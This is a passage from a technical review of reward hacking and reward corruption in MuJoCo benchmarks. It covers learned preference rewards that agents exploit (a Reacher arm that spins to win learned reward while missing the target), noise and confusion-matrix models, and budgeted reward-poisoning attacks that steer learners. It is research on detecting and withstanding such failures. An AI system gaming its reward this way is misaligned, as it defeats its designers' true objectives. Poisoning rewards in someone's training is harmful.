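In Hopper, dropping the control cost leaves $R$ and $R^*$ almost identical, so there would be no reward hacking for a safeguard to catch. In Ant, dropping it can reverse a ranking. Suppose one gait moves at 3 metres per second with a squared torque $\lVert a\rVert^2$ of 2, and a rougher one moves at 4 metres per second with a squared torque of 5. Ignoring the small contact cost, the true reward per step is 3 for the first gait and 2.5 for the rougher one. Without the control cost, the rewards are 4 and 5. An agent that switches to the rougher gait therefore increases its proxy return but lowers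 its true return, which is reward hacking under the update definition, even though no single step looks unusual.

*Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (2020) adds a torque-based term to Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and HalfCheetah (version 2), scales it to the size of the stock reward, and treats the stock reward as the true one. The added term came from earlier work on safety constraints and may conflict with running fast. Over 10 runs per task, the proposed algorithms adapted well to the term by adjusting its influence according to the true reward. They can observe that reward, whereas a safeguard against reward hacking has to work without it.

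Evaluators can also change what counts as success. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) names energy efficiency as the true objective for HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. Three reinforcement learning researchers and two industry practitioners proposed the objectives and rated them over three rounds until they agreed. The results depend heavily on how efficiency is defined. A hopper with its motors off scores best on energy per second but has no score on energy per metre, where a fast gait may beat a slow one. Since Hopper's stock reward barely penalizes torque, almost any good hopper could look wasteful, and a high count of "hacking" could simply mean that the evaluators wanted something the training reward gives little weight to.

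The clearest measurements of what happens when a reward term is dropped come from outside the standard tasks. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a 1.91-metre simulated humanoid with PPO. Bora removed the penalty on twisting the waist for training on rough ground, because the reward settings came from a different robot that turns at the hips. The waist then sat at its 45-degree limit on 100% of steps. The problem was not visible in the logs, where this policy had a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell less often (2.8% of cases against 5.3%).

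Bora gives a general reason for this. Let $g(q)$ be whatever incidental effect a joint angle $q$ has on the return, for example through balance. If no reward term mentions $q$ and $g$ rises steadily, however slightly, the best angle is the joint's limit. A penalty $\mu(q-q_0)^2$ around the normal angle $q_0$ moves the best angle back inside the range as long as

$$|g'| < 2\mu\,(q_{\max}-q_0)$$

so even a small weight can be enough if the incidental gain is small.

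A reward term can fail even when it is kept, if it has the wrong shape. The same humanoid crept forward when commanded to stand still. Its reward for matching the commanded speed followed a bell curve, which is nearly flat at the top, so drifting at 0.2 metres per second still gave 0.85 of the maximum reward. Stepping forward slightly also made balancing easier. A penalty proportional to the speed cut the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

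Whether the twisted waist is a hack depends on the true reward $R^*$. The robot did fall less often, so a designer who cares only about staying upright might accept the posture. The comparison of average rewards is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the two policies were trained on different reward functions, only one of which subtracts a waist penalty.

### Rewards learned from preferences

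In both approaches so far, the experimenters know exactly where the flaw is. With a learned reward, they choose the data and the network and find out only afterwards what went wrong.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern on eight MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah, Ant and Reacher. A person watches two clips of the robot, each 1.5 seconds long, and picks the better one. A network assigns a reward to every step. If $R(\sigma)$ is the sum of these rewards over clip $\sigma$, the method assumes that people choose clip 1 with probability

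$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the actual choices as likely as possible. Meanwhile TRPO trains the agent on the learned reward, and new clips come from the agent's current behaviour.

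With 700 comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated judge, which always picks the clip with the higher true reward, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the true reward. The results with simulated judges are averages of five runs, but those with human judges are from single runs. For Reacher and HalfCheetah, the human judge was one of the paper's authors.

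Christiano and colleagues had to alter the tasks to make the test fair. They removed the torque penalties because a person watching a video can't see torque. They also replaced the early end of an episode after a fall with a penalty, since ending early gives the agent information about the task even when it sees no reward. *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022) changed the tasks more. Its Reacher keeps only the distance term, and its HalfCheetah earns reward for holding its body at 1.25 radians (about 72 degrees) and none for running. "True return on HalfCheetah" can therefore refer to quite different behaviour in two papers on learned rewards.

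The human judges also departed from the Gym formula. Their instructions for Ant put standing upright first and used speed only to break ties. Human feedback clearly beat simulated feedback on that task, apparently because the preference for standing upright helped the agent learn. Some behaviours had no formula. Hopper learned to perform a series of backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, and the result could be judged only by watching it.

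The paper's warning comes from a version that used a simulated judge and collected comparisons only at the start of training. The learned reward captured only part of the true reward, and the agents did poorly. As an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early clips didn't cover, and no new comparisons correct the reward network there. The paper gives an example from the Atari game Pong, where some agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score.

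Tien and colleagues studied this failure in Reacher. They trained an expert on the true reward, mixed random actions into its behaviour to produce episodes of varying quality, and used the true reward to label the better episode in each pair. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, which is the number of pairs that 324 episodes can form, so it probably covered only a few hundred episodes. The learned reward was higher for the better episode in 96.6% of new pairs. They then trained SAC on the learned reward for a million steps, with three seeds.

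| Reacher agent trained on | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |

The agent trained on the learned reward folded its arm and spun fast. Spinning scores far higher than reaching under the learned reward, so SAC did not fail to optimize it. No agent in the experiment switched from reaching to spinning, so the update definition doesn't strictly apply, but the two policies show that the learned and true rewards form a hackable pair.

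The cause was a small error that the agent could magnify. In the training episodes, joint velocity correlated slightly with high reward, so the network learned a slight preference for it. As an invented example, suppose each radian per second adds 0.02 points per step. This hardly affects comparisons between ordinary episodes, but an arm spinning at 50 radians per second gains an extra point per step, or 50 per episode. The problem doesn't show up in test accuracy because no arm spins that fast in the test episodes.

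Removing joint angles and velocities from the network's input greatly improved the true return, but the experimenters had to know which inputs the true reward depends on. Errors in the simulated preferences made the behaviour worse while accuracy stayed high. In one comparison, a model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Penalizing the agent for leaving the range of the training data did not help in the one form that Tien and colleagues tried. They saw the same pattern in their other two tasks, both outside the Gym suite, in which a robot arm feeds a patient or scratches an itch.

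Even when the original agent behaves well, its learned reward may be faulty. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using HalfCheetah, SAC and simulated preferences. They learned a reward while training one agent, then froze the reward and used it to train new agents from scratch. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each.

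The original agent trained for 1 million to 8 million steps, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. When it trained longer, its true return rose but that of the new agents fell. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent produces mostly good clips, so the network learns little about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. If so, the new agents may fail because the reward guides them poorly rather than because they exploit it, and a low true return alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

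The paper also reports that averaging five reward networks prevented these failures, though this result comes from a small two-room gridworld, not HalfCheetah. Christiano and colleagues had already averaged three networks in MuJoCo tasks.

These are early results on simple tasks, and later work has addressed parts of the problem. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same confusion when all preferences come from a fixed dataset. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (2024) also uses MuJoCo robots, but fills up to 90% of the agent's input with noise. On the cheetah, a method that rewires its networks during training was generally more robust than the standard method it builds on. However, random noise is easier to ignore than Reacher's joint velocity because it has no systematic relation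 to the reward.

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ask people to give a reason with each preference, such as "avoids collisions", and use the reasons to steer the network towards the features that matter. They report up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of other methods when the correlations in the data change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a faulty handwritten reward, corrects it with preferences and, like McKinney and colleagues, checks the result by training new policies. The repaired rewards still worked under longer training in traffic and pandemic simulations, but in blood glucose control the true return eventually fell again. That experiment did not include a MuJoCo task.

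The table lists the altered MuJoCo tasks. "Stock reward" means the unmodified reward of the version that each paper used.

| Task and source | What differs from the stock task | How hard the flaw is to find | What counts as true performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, Opryshko and colleagues | +50 after 15 steps in a hidden region | Very unlikely by random motion; TD3 finds it once a target lands there | Stock reward |
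| Ant, Opryshko and colleagues | Ten times the contact force, above force 400 and speed 3.5 | Requires fast running with hard impacts | Stock reward |
| HalfCheetah, Opryshko and colleagues | 1 point per millimetre when the front tip is below −0.23 and speed is above 6 | Requires fast running with a low front | Stock reward |
| Swimmer, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* | Extra torque-based term | Affects every step from the start | Stock reward, which the method can observe |
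| HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant, Shihab and colleagues | A different objective for evaluation | Any gait that trades energy for proxy reward runs into it | Energy efficiency |
| Eight tasks, Christiano and colleagues | Reward learned from comparisons of clips | Nobody planted it; it shows when comparisons stop early | Stock reward without torque penalties, with a penalty for falling |
| Reacher, Tien and colleagues | Reward learned from up to 52,326 simulated preferences | SAC finds it in ordinary training; test accuracy does not reveal it | Distance to the target and control cost |
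| HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues | Learned reward, frozen and reused | Shows only when a new agent trains on it | Stock reward |

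## How is random noise added to rewards, and what does it test?

The flawed proxy rewards described so far consistently overvalue one kind of behaviour or ignore a particular drawback. Other experiments corrupt the reward at random. The usual kinds of noise make learning harder but leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so they give the agent nothing to hack. Researchers still often present these experiments as tests of robustness to faulty rewards. Some random errors do change the ranking, and these can be identified from the expected reward.

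### Adding, replacing and rescaling

In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) corrupted the rewards the agent received in three ways, using Reacher, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. They added Gaussian noise, as an imprecise sensor might. They replaced some rewards with a random number between −1 and 1, and set some to zero to imitate a lost signal or a human teacher who responds only occasionally. In *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*, Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) also multiplied rewards by a random factor.

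| Procedure | Reward the agent receives | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $r^* + \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ | $r^*$ |
| Uniform replacement | a draw from $U(-1, 1)$ with probability $p$, otherwise $r^*$ | $(1-p)\,r^*$ |
| Dropout | 0 with probability $p$, otherwise $r^*$ | $(1-p)\,r^*$ |
| Random rescaling | $u\,r^*$, with $u \sim U(\alpha, \beta)$ | $\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,r^*$ |

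Khraishi and Okhrati drew the factor from 0.5 to 1.5 or from 0.8 to 1.2. Both ranges average 1, so the expected reward stays the same. The typical error is 29% of the reward for the wider range and 12% for the narrower one. They also varied the noise rate, the share of steps that received noise, from 1% to 100%.

### Why zero-mean noise leaves nothing to hack

Suppose the agent receives $r_t = r^*_t + \varepsilon_t$, where the noise $\varepsilon_t$ has mean zero and does not depend on the states or actions. With $T$ again the length of the episode, the expected proxy return of a policy $\pi$ is

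$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t<T} \gamma^t (r^*_t + \varepsilon_t)\right] = J_{R^*}(\pi) + \sum_{t} \gamma^t\, P_\pi(T>t)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t] = J_{R^*}(\pi)$$

The middle step holds because the noise does not affect whether the robot is still upright at step $t$. Every policy therefore has the same expected return under both rewards. Any update that raises the expected return under one reward also raises it under the other, so no update can meet the definition of reward hacking.

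Noise preserves the ranking of policies by expected return if it averages zero for every state and action, even if it depends on the state. Random rescaling around 1 meets this condition. Uniform replacement and dropout multiply every policy's expected return by the same positive number, $1-p$, so they shrink the expected reward without changing the ranking. Romoff and colleagues suggest that uniform replacement could represent misspecification, but in expectation it only scales down the correct reward.

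Noise still slows learning, because the agent has to work out which of its actions were good. The errors largely cancel over a whole episode. With $\sigma = 0.4$, a return summed over 1,000 steps is typically off by about 13 points, which is small compared with a hopper's return of 3,000. But two torques in the same state may differ in value by only a few hundredths of a point. The agent would need about 100 samples of one action to measure its average reward to within 0.04.

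Noise can mislead a critic that has seen little data. If a bad action happens to coincide with a large positive error, the critic may overrate the action. More data corrects this mistake, but it reinforces the high rating if the reward includes a planted bonus for that action.

### Swapping rewards with a confusion matrix

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, studied errors that need not average out. They sort rewards into a few classes and use a table of probabilities, called a confusion matrix, to swap one class for another. The entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the agent receives reward $j$ when the true reward is $i$. For two rewards and a 20% chance of a swap in either direction, the matrix is

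$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the two rewards are 0 and 1, a true 1 produces 0.8 on average and a true 0 produces 0.2. Both cases fit the formula

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = 0.2 + 0.6\,r^*$$

The noise shrinks the gap between the rewards from 1 to 0.6 and then adds 0.2 to each, but the better reward is still higher. In a task of fixed length, this doesn't change the ranking of policies. If a fall ends the episode, the extra 0.2 per step acts as a small healthy bonus.

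A negative shift can do real damage. Wang and colleagues did not use MuJoCo, but one of their tasks, CartPole, has a similar structure to Hopper. The agent moves a cart to balance a pole and gets 1 point per step until the pole falls or the episode reaches 200 steps. If corruption changes the reward to −1 on 30% of steps, the expected reward is still 0.4 per step, and the agent does best by keeping the pole balanced. If this happens on 70% of steps, the expected reward is −0.4 per step, and the agent does best by dropping the pole at once.

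The results fit this calculation. Dueling DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action, averaged 168.6 points at a noise level of 0.3 and 11.8 at 0.7. An agent that learned its reward perfectly would also have dropped the pole at the higher noise level, so the low score does not necessarily mean that the algorithm failed to learn from noisy data.

A matrix can also reverse the order of the rewards themselves. Let $e_1$ be the probability that a true 1 appears as 0, and $e_0$ the probability that a true 0 appears as 1. The expected gap between the two is

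$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*=0] = 1 - e_1 - e_0$$

which is negative when the two error rates add up to more than 1. With $e_1 = 0.7$ and $e_0 = 0.4$, a true 1 yields 0.3 on average and a true 0 yields 0.4. Such a sensor would have to be wrong most of the time about at least one of the rewards.

With three rewards, much rarer errors are enough. Suppose a runner's possible rewards per step are 0, 9 and 10, and the speed sensor sometimes cuts out at top speed, so that a true 10 appears as 0 on 20% of steps:

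$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The expected rewards are now 0, 9 and 8. Over 1,000 steps, the fastest gait has a true return of 10,000 and an expected proxy return of 8,000, while the slightly slower gait has 9,000 under both. Switching from the fastest gait to the slower one is therefore reward hacking, even though each error is random and the sensor never reports more than the true reward.

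### Undoing a known matrix

If the confusion matrix is known, a corrected reward can remove the bias. Replace each received reward $j$ with a new number $\hat{r}_j$, chosen so that the average comes out right for every true reward $i$:

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,\hat{r}_j = r^*_i \quad\text{for every } i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{r} = C^{-1} r^*$$

This works whenever the matrix has an inverse. For the 20% flip, the two equations are $0.8\,\hat{r}_1 + 0.2\,\hat{r}_0 = 1$ and $0.2\,\hat{r}_1 + 0.8\,\hat{r}_0 = 0$. Their solution is $\hat{r}_1 = 4/3$ and $\hat{r}_0 = -1/3$, so the agent treats a received 1 as 4/3 and a received 0 as −1/3, which offsets the swaps on average.

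For the runner with the faulty sensor, the correction changes only the top reward, from 10 to 12.5, so the fastest gait averages 10 again. For the matrix that reverses 0 and 1, the corrected values are −6 for a received 1 and 4 for a received 0, because receiving a 1 is evidence of a bad action.

The correction makes individual rewards noisier. When 20% of rewards are flipped, it raises the standard deviation of the received reward from 0.4 to 0.67. The gap between good and bad rewards grows by the same factor, from 0.6 to 1, so the agent finds it no easier to tell them apart. With only two possible rewards, the correction only shifts and stretches the scale. This is valuable if the noise had shifted rewards in a way that encouraged ending episodes early, or had reversed their order, but otherwise it achieves little.

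Wang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, a version of Q-learning with finitely many states needs at most $1/\det(C)^2$ times as many samples as it would with clean rewards. This factor is about 2.8 for the 20% flip and 100 for the reversing matrix. In CartPole, the correction raised dueling DQN's score from 168.6 to 198.7 at a noise level of 0.3, and from 11.8 to 195.2 at 0.7.

In practice the matrix is unknown, so Wang and colleagues estimate it. They collect repeated rewards for the same state and action, take the most common one as the true reward, and count how often the others appear. This requires that the true reward for a given state and action doesn't vary, and that states recur or can be grouped. It also assumes that the true reward is observed more often than any single wrong one. They report a score of 191.3 in CartPole with an estimated matrix at a noise level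 of 0.7. At that level the most common reward should be the wrong one, so it is hard to see how this method alone could produce that score.

### Confusion matrices for continuous rewards

MuJoCo rewards vary continuously, and a robot almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, adapt the confusion matrix to this setting. They divide the range of rewards into $n$ intervals of equal length $\ell$, numbered from 0. If the true reward lies in interval $y$, the procedure draws a new interval $\tilde{y}$ from row $y$ of the matrix and moves the reward by the distance between the two:

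$$r = r^* + \ell\,(\tilde{y} - y)$$

The reward keeps its position within the interval, so it remains continuous. Chen and colleagues call this a generalized confusion matrix. With enough intervals, it can approximate any random error that stays within the range of rewards.

In their experiments, a fraction $\omega$ of the rewards moves to another interval at random. If the other intervals are equally likely, the expected reward is

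$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = r^* + \ell\,\omega n\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{y}{n-1}\right)$$

On average, the noise raises low rewards and lowers high ones. For six intervals of length 1 and $\omega = 0.5$, a true reward of 2.5 becomes 2.8 on average and a true reward of 3.5 becomes 3.2. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but their order stays the same.

Near the edge of an interval, the noise can reverse the average order of two rewards. A true reward of 2.9 becomes 3.2 on average, while a true reward of 3.1, just across the boundary, becomes 2.8. An agent choosing between two behaviours that steadily earn these rewards would prefer the worse one. A running robot's reward rises and falls within each stride and may cross several intervals, so these reversals probably partly cancel out. The returns that Chen and colleagues report don't show how much of the harm comes from reversals and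 how much comes from slower learning.

### Averaging the noise or taking the most likely reward

Romoff et al. and Chen et al. each train a separate network to predict the reward and let the agent learn from its predictions, but the two networks estimate different quantities.

The method of Romoff and colleagues predicts the average reward for a given state, action and next state. In a simple table of states, the average of $N$ independent samples has $1/N$ of the variance of one sample. A neural network gets a similar effect by pooling samples from similar situations. But averaging doesn't remove bias, so for the runner with the faulty sensor, even a perfect estimator of this kind would learn that top speed is worth 8, and the agent would still prefer the slower gait.

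Chen and colleagues use a classifier to predict which interval the received reward is most likely to fall in, then shift the reward to that interval. Top speed produces a reading of 10 on 80% of steps, so the classifier would predict 10 and the hack would disappear. The method can undo any bias as long as the correct interval is the most common one, so it can't fix a consistent flaw such as Reacher's hidden button, which produces the same reading every time.

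Using the most likely reward is also risky, because a rare high reward may be a discovery rather than an error. With a standard loss function, the classifier tended to assign rare rewards to the most common class, and HalfCheetah's average return across noise levels was 852. A loss that penalises larger mistakes more heavily raised it to 2,127. The method also has to discard old rewards when it estimates the range of rewards. When it used the entire history instead of the latest 20 rounds of training, its return on HalfCheetah without added noise fell from 2,698 to 1,668.

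A reward estimator can also introduce a flaw of its own. Romoff and colleagues tried a version that took only the state as input, so it could not predict the control cost of an action and in effect dropped that term from the reward. In Reacher without noise, agents trained on it averaged −99.9, far below the −43.1 of random actions.

### What happened to PPO

Romoff and colleagues trained PPO for 1 million steps with ten seeds per setting. The table gives the average return over the last 100 episodes.

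| Task | PPO, no noise | PPO, $\sigma = 0.4$ | PPO with reward estimator, $\sigma = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | −131 | 563 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 844 | 1,580 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −29.1 | −25.7 |

The estimator clearly helped against Gaussian noise, though it did not restore scores to their noise-free level. Without noise, it scored about 8% lower on average than the better of two baselines. Under dropout, it helped consistently only at the highest level, when 95% of rewards were missing. Plain PPO still performed well under less extreme dropout, scoring 1,239 on HalfCheetah with 90% of rewards set to zero.

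The gains look larger in the paper's percentages than in these returns. For uniform replacement at 40%, the paper reports an average improvement of 557%, mostly because of a 2,044% improvement on HalfCheetah. The other three tasks improved by 62% on average. The paper divides each gain by the difference between the best baseline's return and a random policy's. On HalfCheetah, these returns were −305 and −272, so the gain was divided by only 33 points. The estimator's return there was 368, about a quarter of what PPO earned without noise.

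Chen and colleagues repeated the same kinds of noise with PPO on the same four tasks, in slightly newer versions for all but Reacher, and found much less damage. They trained for 2 million steps and used 20 seeds. With 40% of the rewards replaced by a random number between −1 and 1, the two papers report these returns for plain PPO:

| Task | Romoff and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
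| HalfCheetah | −432 | 2,928 |
| Hopper | 560 | 2,612 |
| Walker2d | 287 | 1,776 |
| Reacher | −38.0 | −9.0 |

The size of the rewards when the noise was added explains this better than longer training, which is unlikely to be enough on its own. Romoff and colleagues report that setting 95% of Hopper's rewards to zero changed the rewards by a mean squared difference of 0.021. A hopper that stays up earns about 1 point or more per step, so the difference should have been close to 1 or higher. Their code must therefore have scaled the rewards down first, to a typical size of about 0.15. By the same calculation, HalfCheetah's typical reward after scaling was about 0.065.

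On that scale, Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.4$ is almost three times the size of the reward in Hopper and six times in HalfCheetah. Chen and colleagues used noise up to $\sigma = 2$, but a hopper with a return of 2,700 earns at least 2.7 points per step. If they added the noise to unscaled rewards, their strongest noise was weaker relative to the reward than the noise in the earlier paper. Readers can therefore judge how strong the noise is only if a paper reports the size of the reward along with $\sigma$.

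Noise that depends on the range of rewards did more harm. With 50 seeds and ten intervals, Chen and colleagues obtained these average returns in HalfCheetah, with standard errors of about 40 to 140 points:

| Share of rewards moved | PPO | Reward estimator | Corrected reward, known matrix | General Distributional Reward Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,522 | 2,625 | 2,196 | 2,528 |
| 30% | 1,803 | 2,211 | 1,522 | 2,399 |
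| 50% | 948 | 1,166 | 763 | 2,259 |
| 70% | 102 | 150 | 134 | 1,618 |

The last column shows results for the version of their method that has to work out the number of intervals and the range of rewards itself. Among methods without prior knowledge of the noise, it had the best return or came within 5% of the best in 44 of 48 settings (four tasks, three numbers of intervals and four noise levels). Its advantage is largest where the noise is heavy but the correct interval is still the most common. With only six intervals and 70% of rewards moved, its return in HalfCheetah fell to 540.

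The corrected reward did worse than plain PPO at most of these levels, even though it used the true matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because it uses only the received reward, not the state and action, and because they did not tune its scaling setting. The reward estimator improved results in HalfCheetah but worsened them in Reacher at every level. At 70%, it scored −126 in Reacher, compared with −74 for plain PPO.

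### Can noise improve the result?

Khraishi and Okhrati added noise on purpose, hoping that more varied training data would improve exploration. They trained SAC, TD3 and PPO for 1 million steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid, Walker2d and Pusher, in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. They used ten seeds for PPO and five each for SAC and TD3. They then tested every agent without noise, so the scores are true returns in the sense used here.

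Some of the gains look large. SAC's return in HalfCheetah rose from 9,515 to 11,772 when every reward carried a random error of at most 0.001. PPO's return in Walker2d rose from 1,806 to 3,425 when 5% of the rewards were multiplied by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

The noise may not have caused these gains. In HalfCheetah the agent earned around 10 points per step, so an error of 0.001 is only about 0.01% of the reward. Almost every other kind of reward noise, including Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ on every step, also beat the SAC baseline in this task. The simplest explanation is that the baseline scored low by chance, since its five runs had a standard deviation of 1,707, compared with 260 for the best noisy setting.

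The main results are also the best of many attempts. For each algorithm and task, Khraishi and Okhrati tried 15 kinds of noise, including noise in the observations and random early endings, at six rates each. If all 90 settings were equally good, the best would still score about 2.5 standard errors above the average by chance. For SAC in Hopper, where the baseline's standard error was 428 points, that is roughly 1,060 points, which is more than the largest gain they found there (669 points).

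A real effect of noise should also change smoothly with the amount of noise, but the measured effect often doesn't. For PPO, adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$ on half the steps lowered the return in all five tasks, by 15% on average. In Hopper, though, adding the same noise on every step gave the best result of all 90 settings. Khraishi and Okhrati acknowledge that the variation between runs makes firm conclusions difficult.

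Chen and colleagues provide somewhat stronger evidence, but only for one task. In Hopper, PPO averaged 2,123 with clean rewards and between 2,679 and 2,717 with Gaussian noise (standard errors of 81 to 127). They attribute the difference to better exploration and note that other researchers have seen it too. PPO combined with a reward estimator also reached 2,689 without added noise, perhaps because the estimator's errors had a similar effect. If so, a safeguard that makes the reward noisier could outperform plain PPO in Hopper without detecting or preventing any reward hacking.

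## How are biased, adversarial and worst-case reward errors produced?

Deliberately chosen reward errors can push an agent towards a particular behaviour, even if they affect few steps, whereas zero-mean noise slows learning without favouring any behaviour. Some experimenters let a simulated attacker alter rewards within fixed limits during training. Others define a set of possible rewards and judge each policy by the one under which it scores lowest.

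### Corruption with a budget

Security researchers use the term reward poisoning for the deliberate alteration of rewards during training. An attacker with unlimited power could simply replace the reward, so a meaningful test needs a budget. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, limit three quantities. If $\Delta_t$ is the change to the reward at step $t$ of training, the limits are

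$$\sum_t \mathbb{1}[\Delta_t \neq 0] \le C, \qquad |\Delta_t| \le B, \qquad \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{episode}} |\Delta_t| \le E$$

$C$ is the number of steps the attacker may alter, $B$ is the largest change to one reward, and $E$ is the total change within one episode. In the experiments, $C$ ranged from 0.5% to 20% of all training steps. $E$ was less than the difference between the best and worst possible returns. $B$ was larger than that difference divided by the length of a full episode, because smaller changes might not affect any learner.

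For example, suppose a hopper's return can range from about 0 to 3,800 and training lasts a million steps. An attacker who may alter 1% of the steps can change 10,000 rewards, each by somewhat more than 3.8 points, as long as the changes in one episode add up to less than 3,800. The bonus that Opryshko and colleagues planted in Ant would not fit such a budget, because it adds at least 4,000 points per step and would exceed the limit for an episode within a few steps.

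Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows neither the learning algorithm nor the physics of the task. They trained PPO, which is on-policy, and three off-policy algorithms (SAC, TD3 and DDPG) on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Swimmer, with ten repeats. When rewards were corrupted at random times, the agents usually learned policies about as good as without corruption. Corruption that depended on the agent's actions usually lowered the true return for both on-policy and off-policy learners, by an amount that varied with the task and the algorithm.

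Reward errors at random steps are weak because adding $\Delta$ to a random share $\kappa$ of the steps has the same average effect as adding $\kappa\Delta$ to every step. In HalfCheetah and Swimmer, where the episode length is fixed, this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In Hopper and Walker2d, a positive $\Delta$ rewards staying up, as the true reward already does. A negative $\Delta$ encourages falling only if it is large in magnitude.

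Corruption tied to actions can change the ranking while altering few rewards, because the attacker has little left to alter once the agent stops choosing the actions made unattractive. The analysis by Xu and colleagues assumes that the agent finds a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it receives. A low true return in this test therefore does not show that the algorithm is poor, since a better optimiser would follow the corrupted reward more closely.

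Xu and colleagues scored each run by the best policy it produced at any point in training, so an agent that learned to hop and then got worse because of the corrupted reward would keep its earlier score. The results show how much corruption held the agents back, but they can't show a true return falling while the proxy return rises, as the update definition of reward hacking requires.

An attacker may also want the agent to learn a particular behaviour, rather than just perform badly. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) reports that limited corruption can steer state-of-the-art learners to policies chosen in advance. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such attacks to work in linear Markov decision processes, which are simplified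 tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. Some of these tasks resist all but very large amounts of corruption, even if the learner has no special protection. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximate deep reinforcement learning tasks in this form and report that the conditions still separate vulnerable tasks from robust ones. So if an agent with a safeguard withstands corruption, the reason may be the task rather than the safeguard. Experimenters can check by applying the same corruption to the same algorithm without the safeguard.

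### What Robust Gymnasium can disturb

Most researchers write their own corruption code, which makes their results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of tools with more than 60 tasks in eleven families, including the standard MuJoCo tasks in versions 2 to 5, robot arms and hands, mazes, tasks with safety limits and tasks for several cooperating agents. In each task, users can disturb the agent's observed state, reward or action, or the environment itself, for example by varying Ant's gravity between its normal value and about twice that. They also choose the type of disturbance and whether it occurs at every step, at intervals, or only during testing.

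The basic option for rewards adds Gaussian or uniform noise. The user sets the noise's mean or range, which determines whether the error is biased as well as random. Uniform noise between 0.2 and 0.8, a range Gu and colleagues use to disturb observations, would add an average of 0.5 points per step. This would not change the ranking of policies in HalfCheetah, but in Hopper it would have the same effect as raising the healthy bonus from 1 to 1.5.

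The published reward experiments use noise with a mean of zero. In the main experiment, PPO trains on HalfCheetah-v4 with and without Gaussian reward noise, and the trained policies then run without noise. The description gives the larger standard deviation as 0.5 in one place and 0.15 in another. The results are learning curves from three seeds. Gu and colleagues suggest that training with disturbances may improve later performance. In a version of HalfCheetah controlled jointly by two agents, two multi-agent versions of PPO did worse with reward noise, though less so when the noise affected only one agent.

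Gu and colleagues also describe an adversarial mode. Their general account applies it to every part of the system, including the reward, but their evaluation guide restricts it to observations and actions. In their demonstration, a language model receives the current state and reward and returns a slightly altered state. On Ant, PPO lost more return with these alterations than with uniform noise from the same range, and it lost more when the alterations came every 100 steps than every 500. The reward itself stayed correct. Researchers could use the suite to study reward hacking, but none of its published experiments contains a systematic reward error.

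Gu and colleagues also tested constrained reinforcement learning, which relies on a separately measured cost. They added Gaussian noise, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.3, to the cost that two algorithms observed in Walker2d. CRPO's performance deteriorated quickly, while PCRPO was more robust and even scored higher with the disturbance than without it. The suite's baselines include ten algorithms, but each experiment covers only a few of them.

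### Maximising the worst case

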